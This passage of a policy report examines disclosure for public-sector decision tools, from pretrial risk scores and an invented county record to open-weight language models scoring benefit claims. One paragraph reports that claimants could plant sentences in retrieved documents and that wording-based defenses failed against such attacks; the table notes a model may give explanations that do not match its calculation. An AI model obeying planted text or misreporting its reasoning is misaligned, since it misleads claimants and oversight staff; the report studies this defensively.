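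The memorandum also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. ICE's detention tool may fall outside it because officials appear to have set its points and never produced evidence for the weights. The case for covering PATTERN is stronger because statisticians estimated its weights from data. An agency that bases its weights on evidence could therefore face more duties than one that sets them without evidence.

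### What these laws leave out

None of these laws and policies requires an agency to publish separate counts of harsher and milder overrides, so an adherence rate can still hide differences between groups. They also don't require a public record linking each decision to the cut-offs, local rules and software version in force that day.

Rights of access are also limited to what officials have written down, so a court cannot order an agency to hand over reasons that nobody recorded. A request for San Francisco's policy would have produced its rule on weapons, but not the staff's disagreements about how to apply it.

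## Language models with public weights

The tools described so far each turn a fixed set of facts into a score or a result. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, accepts almost any text and replies with text. An agency could give it a benefit claim and ask whether the claim looks suspicious, even if nobody built the model for that job. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that software uses to calculate each reply. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model.

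Two large models became available this way in late 2026. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October and gives its size as one trillion parameters, which are mostly weights. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 and told customers they could run it on their own hardware or customize it with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

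### Why weights reveal less than points

A defense lawyer can look up how much a pending charge adds to a PSA score, but none of Ergo's weights can be interpreted that way. Each fact in a claim affects the reply through a vast number of weights, and its effect depends on the rest of the text. Reading the weights therefore doesn't show a person how the model would treat a particular claim.

The PSA's short list of factors also limits what staff can enter, but publishing a language model's weights doesn't limit what text they can give it. A claimant's surname or spelling in that text could affect the result. The public also can't tell from the weights what task the model is used for. Amazon designed Ergo for software engineering and long office tasks, and its weights would be the same if an agency used it to rank benefit claims.

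Public weights do make scrutiny easier. An agency that keeps its own copy decides when the model changes. Researchers can study confidential records without sending them to a company, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) did in *Street-Level AI* with data on homeless households. They can also examine the model's internal calculations. Bias tests usually change the race or gender stated in the text, but *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that keeps those details neutral and adjusts the internal calculations instead. The paper applies this test to simulated trials, credit decisions, university admissions and diagnoses.

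### What the agency adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides such systems into eight layers, only one of which is the model. The table compares the main things an agency adds with their closest equivalents in a points-based tool.

| What the agency adds | Closest equivalent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions placed before the user's text (the system prompt) | Scoring manual and local rules | The model may not follow them, and rewording can change results |
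| Further training | New points | It can change replies of every kind, and the public weights are no longer the ones in use |
| Retrieved documents | Court and police records | Any wording in a document can affect the reply |
| Sampling settings | None | The PSA's arithmetic gives the same score every time |
| Filters with their own cut-offs | Charge exclusions and flags | A filter may be another model that makes its own mistakes |
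| Permitted tools, such as a database search | The databases staff must check | The model may search different records in similar cases |
| Human review | A judge's power to override | The model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match its calculation |

Sampling settings matter because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. Suppose the only possible answers are "investigate" and "do not investigate", and the model gives "investigate" a probability p. The chance that the software picks it is

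p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

If a model choosing between two answers gives one a 60% chance at a temperature of 1, that chance rises to 69% at 0.5 and falls to 55% at 2. At a temperature of 1, two runs on the same claim would give different answers 48% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of the more likely answer approaches 100%. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical replies, partly because some online services add randomness that users can't control.

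Further training can make even the model's name ambiguous. Mistral trained Large 4 for another three weeks between its public preview and the release of the weights, and its score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%. An agency that reported using "Mistral Large 4" in October could have meant either version. It would also have to report which of the released model's three reasoning modes it used.

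A claimant or landlord could put a sentence meant to influence the model in a retrieved document. The PSA avoids this problem by ignoring what defendants tell staff. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested three defenses that relied on wording, including a warning sentence and a label marking the text as untrusted. All three failed against a search over 100 versions of an attack. Even if an agency published an instruction telling the model to ignore such text, the model might still follow the text.

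### One model, four setups

Suppose a welfare agency uses an open model to score claims from 0 to 100 and investigates those at or above a cut-off. It first asks the model how likely each claim is to be fraudulent, with a cut-off of 70. It then tries three changes, one at a time: lowering the cut-off to 60, asking about overpayments of any kind (including honest mistakes), and giving the model employers' payroll records. The scores below are invented, and "yes" means the agency investigates.

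| Claim | Original setup | Cut-off of 60 | Asking about overpayments | Adding payroll records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three addresses in a year | 82, yes | 82, yes | 55, no | 82, yes |
| B: stated income below the tax record | 74, yes | 74, yes | 90, yes | 35, no |
| C: two missing payslips | 64, no | 64, yes | 76, yes | 20, no |
| D: nothing unusual on the form | 30, no | 30, no | 25, no | 78, yes |

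The agency investigates every claim under at least one of the four setups but no claim under all four, although the weights never change. Frequent moves may suggest fraud but are weak evidence of honest mistakes, so the agency stops investigating Claim A when the question changes. The payroll records show that the extra income in Claim B came from a job that had already ended. They also fill the gap in Claim C and show a job that Claim D left out.

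Choosing the cut-off is also harder than with the PSA. Any risk score must be checked against outcome data to show what it means, but the agency would have to repeat that check against past investigations each time it changed the instruction, because the same score could then indicate a different level of risk.

### Experiments on prompts and settings

Pokharel and colleagues ran the closest real test to this example. Many North American communities use points-based questionnaires to decide which homeless households need help most. The researchers gave several models the answers from St. Louis assessments from 2021 to 2024. For many pairs of households, they asked the models which should get priority for transitional housing, which is scarce and includes long-term support. They then built full rankings from these comparisons.

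The models' rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the rankings based on points. They also predicted caseworkers' real decisions less well than the points, which did not predict them very well either. The basic instruction left out the purpose of the points, which is to put the most vulnerable households first. That omission may explain some of the disagreement with the points, but not why the same model's rankings changed between runs.

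A model's judgment also depends on how the question is asked. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), researchers asked models to judge the same résumé for the same job in six ways, including a yes-or-no decision, a coarse grade and a score out of 100. They then added or removed three qualifications. Scores out of 100 responded most, and yes-or-no decisions responded least. When the researchers removed evidence that the job required, detection ranged from 26% to 87% depending on the model.

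Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, two of them with public weights, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests, using applications that were identical except for names chosen to suggest race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

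Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by an average of only 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest racial effect on the same measure, although the data are also consistent with the two effects being equal. If list order had a similar effect on benefit claims, an agency that listed claims alphabetically would investigate people with surnames near the start of the alphabet slightly more often.

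Rewording the hiring instructions barely changed the gap between Black and white applicants' ratings when the researchers compared the same applications. An initial comparison showed a difference of 0.32 points, but the two groups it compared had received different applications. The result is reassuring about racial gaps under two rewordings, but it doesn't show that individual ratings stayed the same, since everyone's rating could rise or fall together without changing the gap.

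Other experiments also found small effects from wording. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model the materials from an earlier experiment with human judges and asked it first to decide an appeal, then to predict how a range of judges would decide it. The model's rate of upholding the lower court's decision differed from the human judges' rate by 0.21 with the first prompt and 0.23 with the second. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, adding a persona or a polite phrase changed the accuracy of Jev, a model built to make decisions, by less than half a percentage point. For a general chat model, the tests could not rule out an effect larger than two points.

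Those phrases did not alter the question, whereas the agency in the example changed its question from fraud to overpayments. Average accuracy can also hide changes for individuals. If a new phrase turned 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but one claimant in ten would get a different answer.

Tests on less consequential tasks have found larger effects. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave models two prompts with the same meaning for evaluating answers to ten questions, with 20 runs each. The wording changed the majority verdict on several questions. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would make up for an inconvenience such as a delay, and changing the prompt from English to another language shifted their decisions more than any other change. Benefits agencies that handle claims in several languages have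 good reason to test for this, since nobody can predict the effect from the weights.

### What companies disclose about use

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Part of the drop probably comes from a different group of companies and tougher scoring, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had released before.

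The 13 companies averaged 25% on questions about usage data and 29% on questions about impact, which include who uses the model and in which products. None published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. IBM and Writer scored well on both topics, yet both reported that they lacked information from customers about how those customers used the models. The index can give a company credit for explaining that it lacks information and naming who has it, so even a high score doesn't mean outsiders can find out how an agency uses a model.

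Companies that publish their models' weights scored higher on average in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish weights, scored only 32 and 26. A developer may also know less about how customers use a model they download than about how they use one it runs for them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress among 13 organizations and a trend toward sharing information privately.

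*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. It covered 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Only four products had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model behind it.

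These entries were most often empty for products that businesses use to automate their own work, at 66%. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, customers fill in a prompt template and choose what triggers the agent, but they can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't anticipate every use. For many such products, public documents did not show whether anyone could monitor individual runs, which a person appealing a decision might need. The survey covered only publicly available products, so it would not include a system that an agency had built for itself.

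### Publishing the system prompt

Some companies publish the system prompts for their own chatbots, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives credit for publishing the default prompt on at least one channel. These prompts can explain some of a chatbot's behavior. But an agency that runs an open model writes its own prompt, so the developer's default reveals little about how the agency treats claims.

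If the welfare agency published its prompt, outsiders would learn whether it was looking for fraud or for overpayments. They would not learn the cut-off unless the prompt included it, and they would not see the payroll records that the software adds to each claim. They would also need to know when the agency changed the prompt. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested seven models on two social dilemmas in which the prompt contained a pre-filled answer. How strongly that answer influenced the replies depended more on the wording around it than on the choice of model. Tests of the agency's prompt may therefore reveal little about how the tool behaves after the wording changes.

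Publishing the prompt could help people cheat, since a fraudster who knew that the model looked for frequent moves could hide them. An agency therefore has a reason to withhold specific warning signs, but not to withhold whether it is looking for fraud or honest mistakes.

A watchdog that had the weights, the full prompt and the settings could run its own test claims, changing one fact at a time and repeating each test to measure how much the model's answers vary at random. That would be the closest equivalent to a defense lawyer checking a PSA score, but it would cost far more. Even at one byte per parameter, Ergo needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. A claimant who wanted to check one decision would also need the exact text the model received about the claim, including any documents the software had added.

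## What full disclosure of a deployment would contain

A claimant who obtained the exact text that a language model received about her could check one decision, but not how the agency treats everyone else. For that she would need information about the deployment, which is the tool as one organization uses it in one place over one period, with its own data, settings and staff. The nine items below would describe the deployment of a points-based tool. An agency that uses a language model would add its prompt and sampling settings to the local rules.

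| Item | Question it answers | What the agency would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and options | Which decision does the tool inform, and what can it recommend? | The point at which officials use it, every possible recommendation, and the reason for having a tool |
| Formula and running version | How does the software calculate a score today? | Factors, points, software version, and test cases with the right answers |
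| Cut-offs and decision matrix | Which scores lead to which treatment, and why? | Every cell, with the outcome rates and value judgments behind it |
| Local rules | When does something besides the scores change the recommendation? | Charge lists, exclusions and increases |
| Data sources and definitions | What counts as a yes? | Databases searched, edition of the scoring manual, and local instructions |
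| Log of changes | Were the rules the same last year? | Date, old setting, new setting, reason, and who approved it |
| Counts | What do officials do with the recommendations? | Scores, recommendations, decisions, and overrides by direction and group |
| Outcomes | What happened afterwards? | Missed hearings and new arrests among released people, and the number detained |
| Routes of appeal | How can someone correct a mistake? | Whom to ask, the deadline, and how many requests succeeded |

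Full disclosure would include a statement of purpose, because counties use the same tool for very different jobs. Community Justice Exchange's *An Organizer's Guide to Confronting Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools in Decarceration Campaigns* (2019), a handbook for people who want to end pretrial detention, describes three uses of Virginia's pretrial tool. In Madera County, California, staff used it to recommend whether to release someone, and a score of 6 or more usually meant jail. Ada County, Idaho, used it only to choose conditions of release. In Virginia, magistrates set bail without it, and staff later used a revised version to decide who would get pretrial services.

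Each county also chooses which pretrial decisions the PSA will inform. APPR divides a pretrial case into eight decisions, from a police officer's first contact with a person to a judge's choice of release conditions. Some places use the PSA to help police choose between a citation and an arrest. The developers did not design it for that, and nobody knows how well it works for people who are never booked into jail.

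An agency should also state what evidence would make it stop using the tool. Otherwise, no one would have to reconsider its use after a trial that found no benefit, like Dane County's.

Outcome figures should come with a plain explanation of what each label means. According to Community Justice Exchange, the PSA's estimates imply that 92% of people with a violence flag will not be arrested for a violent crime. Someone who saw only the flag would probably guess a much lower figure.

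Prosecutors and staff, as well as defendants, should be able to request corrections to a score, because mistakes can also make a person look safer. Faddoul and colleagues cite, as an example of a data-entry error, a case in which a defendant released on bail with a low risk rating committed a murder in San Francisco.

### Three tests

An agency could publish all nine items in a form that nobody can use. Three questions would reveal whether the disclosure works:

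- Can an outsider recompute a recommendation from the case record?
- Can the public see how often, and in which direction, decisions depart from recommendations?
- Would outsiders notice a change of settings?

Published results in medical research can be hard to recompute. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,967 studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of an illness. Only 12.2% of the studies shared their code. The researchers then used a language model to check 380 code repositories for features that help other people run the code. Of these, 22% specified which versions of other software the code needed, and 37% included any data. Of the 286 that used random numbers, 64% fixed the starting value, which lets a second run repeat the first.

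The review appeared in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026. OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026), a summary from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, where two of the researchers work, described the shared code as "rarely reproducible". That goes further than the preprint, for which the researchers checked the code for helpful features but did not run it. They cite an earlier project that ran notebooks linked to biomedical articles and found that only 5.3% worked from start to finish.

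Rules can increase code sharing without making the code more useful. The journals with the highest sharing rates, including *Nature Communications* at 71%, all give authors guidance on sharing code. But Sounack and colleagues found that journals with more sharing did not necessarily have better-organized code. A county required to publish its software could likewise post files that nobody else can run.

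Recomputing a simple tool's recommendations is more realistic. Lum and colleagues reproduced 97.4% of the recommendations from San Francisco's tool. A disclosure law could require each agency to publish worked cases and have an outsider repeat the calculations.

For the PSA, an agency could publish the formula's result for every possible case. The formula distinguishes three age groups, three levels of recent missed hearings, and whether or not there is a violent charge, a pending charge and an older missed hearing, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. Past convictions and sentences can combine in 19 ways, one for no convictions and 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 for the type of conviction, the number of violent convictions and whether the person was sentenced to incarceration. A spreadsheet with 72 × 19 = 1,368 rows would therefore let anyone check the software against the whole formula.

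### A sample record

Alder County is invented. It uses the PSA, and its record for 2025 might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and options | Staff score everyone booked into jail before the first hearing. The matrix recommends release with reminders (Level 1), monthly calls (Level 2) or weekly meetings (Level 3). Judges may instead detain someone after a hearing. The county will decide in 2027 whether to keep the tool. |
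| Formula and running version | PSA points of 2020, software version 3.2. All 1,368 test cases gave the right answer on January 2. |
| Cut-offs and decision matrix | Level 1 if both scores are 1 or 2, Level 3 if either score is 5 or 6, and Level 2 otherwise. Officials consider a missed arrest four times as bad as needless monthly calls. |
| Local rules | A domestic violence charge raises Levels 1 and 2 by one. A violence flag has no effect. |
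| Data sources and definitions | State court records, the FBI database and the 2022 scoring manual. A case counts as pending until sentencing. |
| Log of changes | On January 1, 2025, the pretrial committee lowered the highest score allowed at Level 1 from 3 to 2, because 24% of people with a new-arrest score of 3 had a new arrest. |
| Counts | In the two tables below. |
| Outcomes | Of 1,720 people released, 344 (20%) missed court and 258 (15%) had a new arrest. Judges detained 280 others. |
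| Routes of appeal | Defendants and prosecutors have two days to ask for a correction. Staff received 46 requests and changed 19 scores. |

The next table compares the recommendations with what judges decided.

| Recommendation | Judge chose Level 1 | Judge chose Level 2 | Judge chose Level 3 | Judge detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 720 | 110 | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| Level 2 | 70 | 450 | 80 | 100 | 700 |
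| Level 3 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 140 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 610 | 310 | 280 | 2,000 |

An outsider can recompute a recommendation from this record. The 20-year-old defendant from the earlier sections has a failure-to-appear score of 2 and a new-arrest score of 3, which put him at Level 2. If police had arrested him in December 2024, he would have been at Level 1, so a case record needs a date. If his 2025 record listed Level 3, the only possible reason would be a domestic violence charge, and his lawyer could check whether there was one.

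The public can also see how often judges overrode the recommendations. Judges followed 1,370 recommendations, or 68.5%, and were stricter in 500 cases and more lenient in 130. The matrix never recommends detention, but these figures count it as stricter than any level. If the county left out the people its judges detained, the adherence rate would rise to 80%, and the figures would omit more than half of the stricter overrides.

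| Group | People | Judge followed the recommendation | Harsher override | Milder override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,200 | 840 (70%) | 270 (22.5%) | 90 (7.5%) |
| Black | 700 | 455 (65%) | 210 (30%) | 35 (5%) |
| Other | 100 | 75 (75%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |

Black defendants received harsher overrides more often than white defendants, and milder ones less often. This difference would give an auditor a reason to compare similar cases.

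The annual tables are less useful for detecting a change of settings. If the county stopped recommending Level 1 on July 1 without announcing it, as ICE did when it removed its release recommendation, monthly counts would show the share of Level 1 recommendations falling from 45% to zero. The annual figure would fall only to about 22%, and outsiders might attribute that to a change in whom police arrested.

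Even monthly counts can miss a small change. With about 167 cases a month, the number of Level 1 recommendations would typically vary by chance by about

√(167 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 6.

If the county changed one cell of its matrix and this moved five people a month out of Level 1, the change would probably not show in the counts. Running the same test cases through the live software every week would expose it, because the same facts would produce a different recommendation.

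### Who needs to see what

The person affected needs one page in plain language. It should list the facts staff recorded, the scores, the recommendation, what would have changed that recommendation and how to correct a mistake. American credit rules offer a guide to its length. O'Shaughnessy notes that regulators think more than four reasons for a refusal are unlikely to help an applicant. One method they accept for choosing the reasons is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average.

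Some courts have not fully disclosed even the tool's results. Community Justice Exchange reported in 2019 that in a few counties in Washington State, judges, court staff and prosecutors could see the results of one pretrial tool, but defendants and their lawyers could not. In Santa Clara County, California, staff told the court their recommendation without reading the score into the record.

A defense lawyer needs the entries behind each fact used in the score, the settings in force when the score was calculated, and any reason the judge gave for an override. The lawyer needs this information promptly, because correcting a score later cannot undo the time a client has already spent in jail.

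An auditor bound by a duty of confidentiality needs the records of every case, including the judge's name and the defendant's race. The auditor should choose which records to check against the original court files, because an agency that chose the sample could leave out its worst mistakes.

The public needs the nine items, with counts reported for groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy. Kentucky's courts already record much of the data these counts require. According to Community Justice Exchange, the courts' data system holds each person's risk score, the bail decision, whether the judge required money and whether the person went free. Researchers can therefore work out how often judges override the tool and in which direction. Alachua County, Florida, tracked how its tool affected the jail population and bail practices, but not racial disparities. Armstrong County, Pennsylvania,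 tracked none of the three.

### Logs and sealed envelopes

Readers of a published record still have to trust that the agency did not rewrite it later and actually used the rules it published. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes cryptographic methods that reduce the need for this trust. The goal is "procedural regularity", meaning that an agency settles on a rule before it knows whom the rule will affect and then applies it consistently to everyone.

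A tamper-evident log is the simplest of these supports. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so an official who rewrote an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and anyone who had saved a recent one could detect the change. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a related system for monitoring government access to encrypted data. Officials could not back-date its records, and the public could audit them without reading their contents.

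A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. In a common form, the agency publishes

c = H(m, r),

where m is the document, r is a long random number and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Later, the agency can reveal m and r, and anyone can check that they produce c. In practice, nobody can work out the document from c, and the agency cannot find a different document that fits.

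The random number prevents anyone from working out a defendant's PSA facts by computing the fingerprints of all 1,368 combinations and seeing which one matches.

An agency could make separate cryptographic commitments to its rule, the facts of a case and the result. A zero-knowledge proof could then show outsiders that the committed rule and facts produce the committed result, without revealing any of the three. A similar proof could show that the result would have been the same if the person's gender had been different. If someone challenged the decision, a court could order the agency to reveal what it had committed to.

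Tools that make random choices, as language models usually do, need another safeguard, because an official could rerun the program until it gave the answer he wanted. Kroll and colleagues suggest deriving all the random choices from one recorded number that nobody involved can control. An auditor could then repeat the run exactly.

Even with these methods, an agency could commit to a meaningless file or destroy the number needed to reveal the file it committed to. Outsiders would know that something was wrong, but not what. A proof that an agency followed its rule also doesn't show that the rule is lawful or fair.

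Cryptography also cannot establish that the recorded facts are true. If a clerk entered someone else's conviction on a defendant's record, the score would be wrong, but the proof would still confirm that the software had calculated it correctly from that record. A log can show that nobody altered an entry, but to check that staff made an entry for every case, an auditor would have to compare the log with the jail's booking list. None of these methods can show why a judge rejected a recommendation.

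Even if software is approved in advance, the version actually running still needs to be checked. In many parts of the United States, voting software must be certified before an election, but Kroll and colleagues report that election officials have often used newer, uncertified versions under pressure to add features or fix faults.

A county that uses the PSA probably doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs, because the formula is already public. It could get most of the benefit by keeping a dated log and sending each new fingerprint to the state's courts. The more elaborate methods make sense mainly where an agency has a good reason to keep its rule secret.

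### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

People who know a rule may change their behavior to get around it. For example, Kroll and colleagues write that if everyone knew which entries on a tax return triggered an audit, cheats would avoid them, and those entries would stop predicting fraud.

The risk that disclosure will help people game the tool depends on how easily they can change the facts it uses. A defendant cannot change his age or erase a conviction, and if he attends every hearing to keep his score low, he is doing what the court wants. A police officer could more easily exploit a list of excluded charges, but officers can usually learn how the list works from their own cases, so keeping it from the public offers little protection.

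A welfare office has a better reason to hide the warning signs of fraud it looks for, but it could show them to an auditor and publish a commitment to them.

Privacy is harder to protect in small groups. In Alder County, only five people in the "other" group received a milder override, and neighbors might work out who they were. Leaving that cell blank would not hide the number, because readers could subtract the other figures in the row from the group's total of 100, or subtract the other groups' milder overrides from the county's total of 130. The county would have to hide at least three more figures or combine several years of data. Either remedy makes it harder for the public to detect unfair treatment of a small group, so an auditor with access to every case matters most for these groups.

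Trade secrets are a weaker objection to disclosing most of the list, because a company doesn't own a county's charge list or the number of people its judges detained. The formula and the running version are the main items that could contain a company's secrets. Idaho law bars trade-secret claims over these tools in court cases. Where no such law applies, a government could require disclosure in the contract, since it has the most power to insist while the company still wants the sale.

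### Cost, pressure on judges and overload

Small agencies may not be able to afford all this work. Harding County, New Mexico, has only a few hundred residents and could hardly employ its own statistician. O'Shaughnessy reports that when Idaho's legislators considered banning biased pretrial tools, a witness asked who would assess the tools and who would pay.

Several of the items should be easy to publish because staff already need the matrix, the local rules and the scoring manual to do their jobs. Counts and outcomes take more work, but a state court system could produce them for every county from one database, which would also make the counties easier to compare. Very small counties would need to combine several years of data, because in a county with ten cases, one decision changes the override rate by 10 percentage points.

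Community Justice Exchange advises campaigners to find out whether their court collects override rates for each judge. But a judge who expects the local newspaper to publish their rate might follow every recommendation to avoid blame, and defendants would lose the protection of an independent decision. The rate is also a poor measure of how good a judge's decisions are, as Angelova and colleagues' results showed.

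But judges exercise public power, and in many places voters elect them. Data on individual magistrates also revealed the inconsistency in Harris County. One compromise would be to publish the range of rates without names and give the named figures to an auditor. Residents would learn, for example, that one judge detained people three times as often as another, and could ask the court to explain. This would not work in a county with two judges, where people could guess whose rate was whose.

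To avoid overwhelming readers, which Heald warned about, an agency could start with a summary as short as Alder County's and link each entry to the full documents. The three tests would help here too, since the public can't usefully see the overrides if an expert needs a week to interpret the disclosure.

### Disclosure without power

Some critics think disclosure achieves little unless someone can act on it. O'Shaughnessy draws on an account by Metcalf and colleagues in which accountability has three parts: people who supply information, a forum that evaluates it, and consequences. Idaho's law on pretrial tools supplies the information but leaves evaluation and consequences mainly to defense lawyers, researchers and watchdogs. A national group used the law to obtain records, but the Idaho organizations O'Shaughnessy consulted had not sustained any work devoted to these tools.

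Records alone can achieve little. Researchers could see from Kentucky's records that judges often rejected recommendations to release people. But the state still had a higher pretrial detention rate than the national average, according to Community Justice Exchange.

The group's guide suggests "community control", which would give an independent body that includes residents power over a tool's local settings. Another body would monitor racial disparities and the number of people in jail. Residents could then change a rule such as San Francisco's on violence flags, not just read it.

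These critics are right that publication does not force anyone to act, but a board without good records would not know which setting to change. Information alone can also lead to a correction when officials are willing to respond, as when the Justice Department corrected PATTERN's points.

A county could strengthen its disclosure by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular results. Alder County might promise to hold a public meeting whenever judges override the tool with a harsher option in more than 20% of cases. With harsher overrides at 25%, it would already have to hold one. It might also promise to suspend the tool whenever a test case gives an unexplained answer.

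### Tools to abandon

Better explanations will not satisfy people who think courts should not use these tools at all. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organization that once supported risk tools, now opposes using them to detain people or restrict their freedom before trial. It regrets not fully considering the objections of civil rights groups, researchers and people who had been through the justice system. It also opposes bonds that require money up front, so it is not asking courts to go back to cash bail.

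The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments* argues that the tools rely on biased data and cannot produce equitable results. Community Justice Exchange argues that arrest records are better evidence of what police do than of what defendants will do, and that calling some people "risky" makes jailing them seem justified. If these critics are right, a carefully documented tool could do more harm than a poorly documented one, because the public would be more likely to trust it.

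Disclosure cannot answer this objection. A tool could pass all three tests and still penalize people for living where police make the most arrests. A county that believes its arrest data are too biased to use should not keep the tool merely because it can explain every score.

Even if a county abandoned its tool, judges would still have to predict whether a defendant would return to court, and they would still see the same arrest records. Residents would therefore still need the county's detention figures, outcomes and routes of appeal.

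Disclosure can also help people decide which tools to abandon. Outcome data may show that a score barely distinguishes between people who return to court and people who don't, or a trial may show that a tool changes decisions without improving anything. Sometimes the list of recommendations a tool can make is enough to decide, as with an immigration tool that cannot recommend release.
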